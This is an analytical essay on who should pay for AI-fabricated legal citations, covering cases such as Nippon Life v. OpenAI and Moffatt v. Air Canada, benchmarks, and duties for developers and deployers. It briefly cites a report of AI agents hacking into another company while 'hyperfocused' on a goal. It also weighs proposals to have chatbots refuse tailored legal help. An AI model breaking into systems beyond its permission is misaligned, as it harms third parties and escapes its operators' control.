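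The developer only has to do this when a user asks for a court document. The prompts that Liu and colleagues used are obviously requests of this kind, and a model could easily recognise most requests like them. It should then run the lookup, attach the links, and warn the user that judges penalise people for invented cases. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also suggest that free services could switch to a stronger model for such requests, or decline them if the model isn't good enough.

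### Does being able to fix the problem give a reason to?

Calabresi and Hirschoff's test requires the developer to be well placed to compare the cost of errors with the cost of preventing them. The developer knows much less about the cost of errors than about the cost of prevention, because it sees the draft but usually not the filing, the opponent's response or the judge's order. The orders are mostly public, but they often don't identify the AI tool.

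Not knowing what happened in court is hardly an excuse for fake cases, because a developer can look up the citations in its own model's output. Liu and colleagues did this from outside the company with 92 prompts. The missing feedback matters more for subtler errors, which someone can find only by reading the case.

Developers may also be testing on the wrong questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* points out that legal benchmarks use questions in which experts have put the relevant facts in order. Self-represented people leave facts out, bury them in a long story, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. In one study the paper cites, models filled in missing information without saying so 41.1% of the time. A model could score well on every legal benchmark, and its developer could still not know how often it misleads tenants.

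The bigger problem is that the $500 harm in the example falls on the opponent and the court, who are not the developer's customers. A developer that considers only its own costs has no reason to spend $5 to protect them, so this is a natural place for liability.

The effect of liability depends on how often injured people collect. Suppose they recover their $500 from the developer in a share q of the filings with errors. Without the check, the developer expects to pay 0.3 × q × $500 = $150q per document. With the check, it expects to pay $50q under strict liability, plus $5 for the check itself, so the check saves it money only if q is above 5%. Under negligence, a developer that runs the check owes nothing to injured people, so the threshold falls to about 3.3%.

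Few people would sue a large company over $500, so q could easily be below either figure. Courts could make up for this by awarding more than the harm in the cases that succeed. Polinsky and Shavell's formula sets the award at the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. Higher awards fail with a tenant who has never heard of the penalty and couldn't pay it, but a large developer has lawyers who will read the first judgment, and it can usually pay.

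### Refusals, prices and careless users

A developer facing liability could stop helping with court documents instead of improving its model. In the example, strict liability for every error would cost it $55 per document even after it ran the check. The son in *Jarrus* paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, and many people pay nothing. If the developer couldn't charge much more for legal drafting, refusing to do it would be the cheapest response.

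That could leave everyone worse off. Suppose the draft is worth $300 to a tenant who can't afford a lawyer. The developer would have to pay the whole $55 but would receive almost none of this far larger benefit. Liability would then make the developer count the harm to opponents while it still ignored most of the benefit to users. A negligence rule is safer here, because a developer that runs the required check pays $5 and can keep offering the service. However, the developer then pays nothing for the errors that remain, so it has less reason to reduce them further.

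The size of this problem depends on the error rate. If a better model and the same $5 check brought the chance of an error down to 1%, strict liability would cost about $10 per document. Developers with the most accurate models could therefore afford it, but it could drive out the others, including those that give their models away. Some of those models are poor enough that litigants would be better off without them. But losing these developers would also reduce competition, and people could still download the open-weight models elsewhere.

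Better service also costs money, even without liability. In the Thai test, answering one question with the search tool cost about $1.74 with Claude Fable 5.2, 13 cents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.4 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model. Their legal answers scored 7.55, 7.28 and 6.39 on a ten-point scale. A developer could switch a free user to a model comparable to GPT-6.1 Sol for a few questions about a court case without much expense, but doing so for every question from every free user would cost far more.

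Users might also check less if they knew the developer would pay for errors, though this is a smaller worry for people who already check nothing. Users would still have some reason to check, because they could lose their cases and courts could still hold them to their own duty under Rule 11.

Better models could make users less careful even without any change in the law. In the earlier example, a well-informed filer checks when the chance of an error is 30%, because skipping the check costs $150 on average. If the model improves until that chance is 1%, skipping costs only $5, and the same filer reasonably stops checking. The error rate in that person's filings then rises from almost zero to 1%. For someone who never checked, it falls from 30% to 1%. Many self-represented litigants seem never to check, so better models should reduce errors overall, though by less than the test results imply.

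### Reputation and competition

Developers have made much progress in preventing errors without having to pay damages in court. ChatGPT's rate of false citations fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in less than a year, and the near-perfect Thai results came from companies competing to have the best model. An invented case embarrasses the company whose product wrote it, and law firms, which buy research tools year after year, can compare products and switch.

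Competition works less well for free services. Liu and colleagues found that error rates in the free version of ChatGPT had stopped falling by late 2025. Its users are poorly placed to complain. A litigant may never find out that a citation was false. One who does has usually finished with the case, and cannot tell whether another chatbot would have done better.

General rankings don't help much either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared their Thai law results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking based on coding, agentic and knowledge tests. The two rankings broadly agreed across 13 models, with a correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was only 0.19 among the top eight. Claude Fable 5.1 was sixth on the index and first on Thai law. Eight models are too few to establish much, but someone who chose a chatbot by its general ranking could easily miss the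 best one for a legal question.

Liu and colleagues want developers to prioritize monitoring legal error rates, even in free models. Publishing those rates would improve competition, because journalists, court help desks and legal aid groups could compare chatbots for people who will need one only once. It would help opponents and judges less, because they bear much of the burden of errors but don't choose which chatbot the other side uses.

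## Could injured parties make a developer pay?

The threat of damages affects a developer only if injured people can win and collect often enough. In the earlier example, a $5 check paid for itself only if injured people recovered their $500 in more than about 3% to 5% of the filings with errors. American law offers several routes to such a recovery, though none was designed for chatbots. An insurance company has made the most prominent attempt so far, over dozens of filings rather than a single bad citation.

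### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover through her employer, the logistics company Nippon Express USA. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), describes what followed in the complaint it filed against OpenAI in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019, then stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding that she was no longer disabled. She sued through lawyers and settled in January 2024, accepting a payment and giving up all claims connected with the policy. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning that she could not bring it again.

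A year later she asked one of her lawyers about reopening the settlement. He reminded her that she had signed a release. According to Nippon, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT's answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted. In it she argued, among other things, that the lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. In February 2025 the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason" to do so.

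By then Dela Torre had sued two other companies in a second case, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon's complaint lists 30 filings in the first case after the motion to reopen and, excluding one duplicate, 57 in the second. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) gives a total of 74, apparently because it omits some separate requests for the judge to accept facts without proof. Nippon attributes all the filings to ChatGPT, mainly because their phrasing, layout and icons match ChatGPT's output. Dela Torre had also told the court that she saw ChatGPT as a tool for people like her.

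The complaint identifies only one fabricated citation, to *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 federal decision from South Carolina about arbitrating a benefits claim. Nippon's lawyers found unrelated cases at the cited location in the law reports. When they asked ChatGPT about the case, it produced a summary with the same reference and year. The real *Carr v. Gateway* is a 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision about a computer maker's arbitration clause.

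Nippon wants $10 million in punitive damages and $300,000 for its legal costs, or about $3,400 for each filing it lists. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal help and from practising law in Illinois. It did not sue Dela Torre herself (National Law Review, *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise*, 2026).

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), it argued that Nippon should go after the people who misuse ChatGPT, not OpenAI. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also said that Dela Torre was entitled to use ChatGPT to represent herself, and that the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments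 were appropriate. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) reviewed both sides' arguments.

This case is a poor test of what happens to one-shot players. Dela Torre had dozens of later chances to apply a lesson, and she kept filing after a judge had told her plainly that the settlement stood. Nippon is a repeat player with its own litigation lawyers, and it had demanded arbitration against her in January 2025. A landlord who spends $500 looking for a fake case that one tenant cited has much less reason to sue OpenAI.

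### Unlicensed practice, interference and abuse of process

Nippon could win on all three of its claims without proving that any citation was false.

The unlicensed-practice claim is based on the Illinois Attorney Act, which says that "no person" may practise law without a licence. Illinois courts have long treated preparing court papers and advising clients as legal practice, so the harder question is whether OpenAI did these things. Kalish thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reaches much the same conclusion about ChatGPT if it were a person. Illinois also has a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls it the obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon didn't rely on it.

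Earlier disputes about self-help products give developers some support. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes how a court overturned, on free-speech grounds, a non-lawyer's 1967 conviction over a best-selling book on estate planning. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court held that the website LegalZoom was not practising law when it filled in forms using its customers' answers. ChatGPT does more than the book or LegalZoom, because it chooses the arguments and writes the motion for a particular person's case.

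Even if this claim succeeded, it would do little to reduce AI errors. A developer without a licence would be as liable for a perfect brief as for one with ten invented cases, so refusing to draft court papers would protect it but adding a citation check would not. Tenants could therefore lose a useful tool without the remaining tools becoming more accurate.

To prove interference with contract, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about a valid contract and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it, without justification, and that the breach caused a loss. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent. According to Kalish, Nippon replied that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, as shown by how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it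 monitors chats. Nippon also pointed to OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI separately described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too" by praising ChatGPT's legal help while describing it as a mere predictor of words. That seems a little unfair, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. But OpenAI's description of how its agents behave makes it harder to argue that words like "knowing" never apply to its models. Whether a chatbot can know or intend anything doesn't matter for most fabricated citations, because the user and the opponent have no contract for it to interfere with.

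Abuse of process requires an ulterior motive and an improper use of court procedure. Nippon alleges that Dela Torre filed out of anger, to punish the company, and that OpenAI helped her. The decisions Nippon cites for holding helpers liable come from outside Illinois, including South Carolina, New Mexico and North Carolina. A tenant who cites an invented case while honestly trying to keep a home has no ulterior motive, so this claim doesn't fit either.

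### Product liability and negligence

The lawyer Eran Kahana argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that Nippon's case is really about a badly designed product. A product has a design defect if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. Fabricated citations fit this test well because developers have known about the risk since at least *Mata*, and looking up each citation before showing it to the user is a plausible alternative design.

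Kahana's different alternative is to make the system refuse to give any legal conclusion tailored to the user's own situation. That might have stopped ChatGPT from telling Dela Torre that her lawyer was manipulating her. It would also deny a tenant most of what makes a chatbot helpful, even if every citation were real.

Kahana acknowledges that no court had yet applied product liability to generative AI in this context. The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Someone suing over a fake case citation would argue that the lack of a citation check is a design flaw, and the developer would respond that the citation is a form of expression.

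The larger obstacle is the economic-loss rule, which generally prevents people from using product liability or negligence to recover purely financial losses. Illinois adopted it in *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), and most states have some version. A fake citation wastes lawyers' time and may lead to penalties or a lost claim, but it doesn't physically hurt anyone or damage property. Each side in an American lawsuit also normally pays its own lawyers, so an opponent would need an exception to that rule as well.

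Illinois makes an exception to the economic-loss rule for businesses that supply false information to guide others in their business transactions. But the exception protects people who relied on the information, and a landlord's lawyer who looks up a fake case and exposes it never relied on it. The tenant did rely on it, but to defend against an eviction, which is hardly a business transaction.

A negligence claim also requires the injured person to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the loss. OpenAI, sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be much weaker in a case about fabricated citations, because a developer can find those by testing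 its own model. Causation would be harder to prove, because the user signs the court filing and has a legal duty to check it. A judge might treat the user's failure to check as the real cause, or divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

The economic-loss rule does not block suits over deaths, so they will probably settle some of these questions before any suit over fake citations does. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept their daughter alive, and that it was effectively practising medicine without a licence. In the Florida State litigation, a victim's widow is contesting OpenAI's reliance on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling for her could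 help people who sue over fake citations, but they would still face the economic-loss rule.

Users might also consider suing for legal malpractice. The legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told Bloomberg Government that such a claim requires some kind of contract to give legal advice. Pierga cites a broader test from Minnesota, where a lawyer-client relationship can arise when someone seeks and receives legal advice from an attorney and a reasonable person would rely on it. OpenAI's policies make such reliance look less reasonable. Since 29 October 2025, they have prohibited using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. ChatGPT still drafts legal documents on request, and OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed.

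### Consumer protection and a New York bill

Consumer-protection laws avoid some of these problems. They generally apply when a business misleads customers about something important, and customers can often recover financial losses. Someone who paid for ChatGPT because of a misleading claim about its legal ability might have a case.

Kahana relies heavily on publicity about ChatGPT passing the bar exam. Nippon's complaint mentions the score, 297, but does not allege that Dela Torre relied on it. OpenAI could also point to its warnings not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. An invented case is itself a false statement to the user, but a court would have to treat the chatbot's output as a statement by the company. Opponents would usually have a weaker claim than users, because the developer did not sell them anything or make any statement to them.

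States can also sue developers under consumer law, as Florida has done with OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The suit raises children's privacy, so it won't decide who pays for a bad brief.

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make a company that runs a chatbot liable for actual damages if the chatbot gave substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give. The company could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine. A user could sue over a fabricated citation without proving a contract or an intent to deceive. But the bill has the same weakness as Nippon's licensing claim, since it targets unlicensed advice whether or not the advice is accurate. To reduce fake case citations, a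 legislature could instead make the developer liable only if it had not looked up the citations.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether to do so. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. Developers can't use contract terms to exclude this liability.

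Fabricated citations will nevertheless fall outside the directive in almost every case. The directive compensates people for death, personal injury, property damage and data loss. Under its introductory recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. A court penalty, an opponent's legal bill and a lost claim for money are all pure economic losses. An insurer like Nippon could not use the directive even for a covered type of loss, because companies can't claim under it.

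Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a litigant who became ill after losing a home could conceivably claim. They would need medical evidence and would have to show that they lost because of the fake case, when they might have lost on the facts anyway. People with financial losses will have to use national contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

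### What users agree to

Users who find a legal route still have to overcome the terms they accepted. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined terms collected from 86 AI products between January and May 2025. The products came from a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI sites and a law firm's list of tools its clients wanted to track. At least two research assistants read each set of terms, and Newman and Sawicki resolved any disagreements.

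| What the terms do | Share of the 86 products |
|---|---|
| Exclude or limit warranties | 97.7% |
| Allow only the provider to change the terms | 88.4% |
| Rule out negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Choose where disputes take place | 81.4% |
| Send users' claims to arbitration | 54.7% |
| Ban class actions | 51.2% |
| Shorten the time limit for claims | 11.6% |

American courts generally enforce most of these terms. Some providers go further and disclaim all liability for the results of using the product. Newman and Sawicki think it is unclear whether courts will accept that. Even an unenforceable term can discourage a user who doesn't know it can't be enforced.

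Arbitration clauses are less common in the terms of AI products than in other online terms, where an earlier survey found them in 66%. Of the 47 AI products that have one, 31 still let users go to small-claims court. That could suit someone who has lost a few hundred dollars, though they would again be representing themselves, quite possibly with another document drafted by a chatbot.

OpenAI lets users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account or of a change in its terms. Few one-shot players will opt out. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. A tenant who opens an account to answer an eviction notice has no reason to think about suing OpenAI until a judge rejects the AI's citations. By then, the 30 days may well have passed.

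A developer can also use its terms against the person who sues. Oliver Roberts, the law professor who proposed mandatory links, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its rules on legal advice. He expects the policy to hurt mainly people without lawyers, who will keep using ChatGPT for legal help anyway.

These terms don't bind an opponent who receives a chatbot-drafted brief, because the opponent never agreed to them. Nippon could therefore sue OpenAI directly in federal court. People without lawyers often face landlords, insurers, lenders or public bodies, so the parties with the best access to the courts are often repeat players already. The one-shot user who pays the penalty did agree to the terms and must overcome them first.

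### How a developer could use its experience

Galanter's theory suggests that a developer would have further advantages once claims began, because it could consider the whole series of cases while each user would care only about their own.

Arbitration may favour a developer because it is a repeat player. At the recovery rates Amsler found in employment cases, a user who won a $500 claim would receive $240 from a one-shot opponent but only $55 from a repeat player. Those cases are from the 1990s and don't involve chatbots, so the rates may not apply here. Repeat employers may also have settled the strongest claims before a hearing, which would lower the remaining awards even if the arbitrators were fair.

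An award also doesn't bind the arbitrator in the next case. Newman and Sawicki found that 13 products require disputes to stay confidential, and 12 of those also require arbitration. A developer that has defended a hundred such claims will know which arguments worked, but the next user to bring a claim may find no public record of them.

A developer can try to choose which cases produce a precedent by settling strong claims before a ruling. Suppose a tenant has a strong claim for $500, and a ruling in the tenant's favour would expose the developer to 10,000 similar claims, or $5 million in total. The developer could offer the tenant $20,000 to end the case. The tenant would give up a lot by refusing, because the offer is 40 times the loss and a ruling that helps other people would bring the tenant nothing extra. The developer would still avoid most of the $5 million.

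*Garcia* shows how this can leave the law unsettled, whatever the companies' reasons. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no appeals court decided whether the judge had been right to treat the app as a product. A developer would prefer to fight a case like *Nippon*, where the plaintiff is a large insurer, the user ignored both her lawyer and a judge, and OpenAI can present itself as defending access to justice. If OpenAI wins a broad ruling that a chatbot cannot practise law or intend anything, it could cite that ruling against a far more sympathetic plaintiff. This is a prediction from Galanter's theory, and there is no evidence that OpenAI has settled claims about fabricated citations to avoid a precedent.

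### Who could match a developer

Class actions let many one-shot players act together through lawyers who are repeat players. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users proposed one in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled users about the privacy of their conversations. In another privacy case, OpenAI argued that the user had consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026).

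Users who get past an arbitration clause can still lose in court. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' claims about its cloud-computing arrangement with OpenAI into arbitration, but persuaded the judge to dismiss the proposed class's antitrust claim. Fabricated citations would create a further difficulty, because a judge would have to work out how much each person lost from a fake citation. A claim that every subscriber overpaid by the same amount would suit a class action better, but it would not compensate opposing parties or the courts.

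Lawyers sometimes get around a ban on class actions by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once. The company may then owe a fee for each one. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, which it had resisted even though its own agreements called for arbitration. This tactic works only if a law firm can find thousands of people with similar claims. That would be hard with fabricated citations, because relatively few cases are on record and many don't name the AI tool.

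Insurers are better placed to find such patterns. A liability insurer that defends thousands of landlords pays the lawyers each time a tenant's filing cites an invented case, and it can often take over the landlord's claim against whoever caused the loss. It can compare cases, pay for an appeal and refuse a settlement that wouldn't cover its legal bills in later cases.

But an insurer's interests can differ from those of a self-represented litigant. Nippon wants an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. A company that regularly faces claimants without lawyers would benefit from such an order even if ChatGPT never invented another case, since fewer of those claimants could put an argument together. Making it easier for opponents to sue developers could therefore leave one-shot players worse off, unless the remedy were limited to false citations.

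Public enforcers have a better reason to consider both sides. A state attorney general can sue over a pattern of small losses that nobody would litigate alone, and can seek a change to the product as well as money. Users' arbitration clauses probably wouldn't block such a suit. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not bind a federal agency that had never signed it. But enforcers have limited staff and many other complaints about AI, and a fabricated citation looks minor beside a death or a violation of a child's privacy.

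Statutory damages, a fixed sum set by law, would spare claimants from proving how much they lost. Oregon passed a chatbot law in 2026 that lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation. If a similar law covered fabricated citations, opposing parties could recover damages without arguing about the economic-loss rule, and lawyers would have more reason to take their cases.

The sum would have to be large because people record so few errors. If all 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database had led to a $1,000 award, developers would have owed about $2.3 million in total. That would pay for the $5 check in the earlier example on about 467,000 documents, and people have probably drafted far more court papers than that with AI since 2023. A developer that considered only its own costs might therefore pay the awards and skip the check. A large enough award would make checking cost less than paying, and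 an exemption for developers that look up every citation would let them avoid the award without refusing to help users.

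## What could firms that build on AI models be made responsible for?

Many people use an AI model through a product from another company, called a deployer. A lawyer may use the research assistant that comes with Westlaw, a tenant may pay for an app that drafts legal letters, and a passenger may ask an airline's chatbot about a refund. Deployers usually know the task better than the model's developer does. A company that sells an eviction-defence app, for example, knows that tenants will file what it drafts. Like a developer, it also serves many people over time and can learn from each error.

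A deployer's engineering choices also affect how often its product is wrong. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, paired two search methods with four models and asked 317 questions about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. On the data protection questions, 20.1% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim with a keyword search, and 36.2% did with a search that matches meaning. With GPT-4, the keyword search did worse, at 30.9% against 20.1%. Only someone who tests the finished combination would discover this, and that is normally the deployer. The exact rates are uncertain, because a stricter count of outright contradictions was sometimes higher than the broader count that should have included it.

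### Could deployers act as gatekeepers?

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who won't approve a fraudulent client's books. It is most useful when penalties on the wrongdoers don't work, which is roughly the problem with one-shot players. The intermediary must be able to detect the wrong and block it at reasonable cost, and its customers must not be able to go elsewhere easily.

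The comparison with fraud is imperfect because a fraudulent client will look for a laxer accountant, while a tenant who wants real cases has no reason to avoid an app that checks them. The tenant may still leave if the checks make the app slower or more expensive.

Deployers should be able to detect some errors very easily. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), court-appointed lawyer Steven Howe used Westlaw's CoCounsel to draft briefs for a man appealing his sentence. The briefs attributed three quotations to real sources that did not contain them, and misdescribed two real decisions. Howe admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked them properly. The judges removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They did not penalize Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, which was not a party.

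A text search of the cited sources would have shown that none of the three quotations appeared in them, and Westlaw sells access to such sources. The misdescribed decisions would have been harder to catch, because that required understanding what the judges had decided.

### What tests of legal research tools have found

Some vendors of legal AI tools used to advertise that they had solved the problem of hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with just over 200 questions. They registered the questions in advance so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

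Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each did so on just over one in six, and Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Links to sources didn't prevent hallucinations. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

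These results are out of date. The team ran the tests in spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that they did not cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on the current products.

The closest later test of the same vendors, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), used a different task. It asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about which states have particular unemployment insurance rules. Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly and Westlaw's tool 58%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules that existed, and half of the rules that Westlaw's tool reported did not exist.

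That test was probably too harsh on the commercial tools. The answer key, compiled by government lawyers, had omissions. The researchers corrected it only for STARA, a tool some of them had helped build, and STARA's score rose from 83% to 92%. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

Smaller vendors did better on ordinary research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal products with ChatGPT, which could search the web, on about 200 questions from law firms. The legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, about the same as ChatGPT's 80%, but scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. On a combined score, every AI product beat lawyers working without AI.

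However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the benchmark. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that Vals allowed at least one major vendor to take part and then withhold its results. The published scores may therefore make the industry look better than it is.

None of these tests covered consumer legal apps, whose users are more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that a model may build its answer on the mistake. Das and colleagues found that questions typical of ordinary citizens generally led to more errors than those typical of legal experts. But the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on questions with a false premise, so a well-designed product can handle them. An app for evictions only could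 also ask for the state, the date of the notice and the type of lease before it drafts anything.

### A general chatbot is one click away

Blocking the simplest errors should not cost much. A deployer can run the same automatic lookup as a developer and pay someone to check the doubtful citations. At $30 an hour, a ten-minute check would cost $5. Deciding whether a real case supports an argument is more expensive because it takes more skill and, as Demir found, a lot of human review.

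Kraakman's last condition is the hardest to meet. If an app becomes slow, expensive or unwilling to answer, a tenant can use ChatGPT for free instead. Even lawyers often use general chatbots. Pfefferkorn could identify the tool in 34 of the lawyers' cases. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT, six a Westlaw product and three a Lexis product. These figures don't show which tool is least reliable, because nobody knows how many lawyers used each one without getting caught.

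A duty on deployers could increase errors by driving users to less accurate tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app makes an error in 10% of documents and a general chatbot does so in 30%. A new duty cuts the app's rate to 5% but raises its price, and a fifth of its users switch to the chatbot. The average error rate for those who used the app before the duty is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, the same as before, and it would be higher if more of them switched.

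If the chatbot's error rate were also 10%, people who switched would be no worse off than before the duty. The Vals results suggest that the gap may already be small for well-framed research questions, but Vals tested a paid version of ChatGPT on questions that law firms wrote. Putting a similar duty on developers would also reduce the problem, though open-weight models would remain available.

Law firms are less likely to switch, because they need the case databases that come with the legal tools. Gatekeeping by deployers should therefore work better for lawyers than for one-shot players without a lawyer.

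### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company's own customer-service chatbot fits Kraakman's last condition much better, because someone who wants to know an airline's refund policy can't get an authoritative answer from a rival chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, heard a case about a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused him the reduced fare and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot.

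The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The link did not excuse the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another.

The result fits an older argument for making firms liable for harm their employees cause. According to *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, the standard case for that rule is that the employees at fault probably couldn't pay for the harm themselves. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot, which has no money.

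Moffatt represented himself in his only case and won against a repeat player. But the decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not order Air Canada to test or correct the chatbot for other passengers. The case also concerned a company's statement about its own fares. When a legal app generates a fake precedent, the false statement is about the law, and the opponent who has to look up that precedent never relied on the app.

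### The DoNotPay order

DoNotPay, an American consumer app, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had not tested whether the app's output matched a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to assess its quality. DoNotPay settled, and the final order in early 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also barred the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

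The order made DoNotPay responsible for proving its claims, whereas a user who sued would normally have to prove them false. But it did not set a maximum error rate or require the company to check citations. DoNotPay could comply by changing its advertising and leaving its drafts as they were. The order binds only DoNotPay, although other companies can infer from it that the FTC may ask for their evidence too. It also does not help an opponent recover the cost of answering a bad filing.

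### Which duties would protect a one-time user?

Lawmakers could require every deployer to have evidence for its accuracy claims. They would need to define "error" carefully, because LexisNexis's promise was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. Pfefferkorn argues that vendors' marketing "shouldn't outgun their disclaimers". The requirement would help law firms choose between products, and it might stop some tenants from trusting an app too much. It would do nothing about a general chatbot whose developer makes no claims about legal work.

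A duty to link to sources would improve the product itself. The links should lead to the relevant passage, since few tenants will read a 40-page opinion to find one sentence. The duty should also cover every statement of law, not just those with a citation. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected the software was hiding citations to overruled decisions while leaving the false statements in place.

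Error reporting would show which products work. *From Process to Evidence* calls for error rates for each legal task and product version, and for shared tests that are kept up to date. Its precedent is software that sorts documents for disclosure in lawsuits, which courts have accepted for more than a decade because people can check a sample and measure how much the software missed. A brief is harder to score, but counting fake cases and false quotations in a sample of drafts would be fairly simple.

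Voluntary testing has produced an incomplete picture. Thomson Reuters three times refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's tool, and granted it only after they released their first results. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication.

Deployers could also report individual errors to the people affected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates the *Farris* errors to 21 October 2025, when Howe filed his main brief. The judges issued their opinion more than five months later. A deployer that learned of a false quotation could search its records for other drafts containing the same words and warn those users, some of whom would still have time to correct their filings. Legal drafts are often confidential, so software would have to do the search without showing the drafts to staff.

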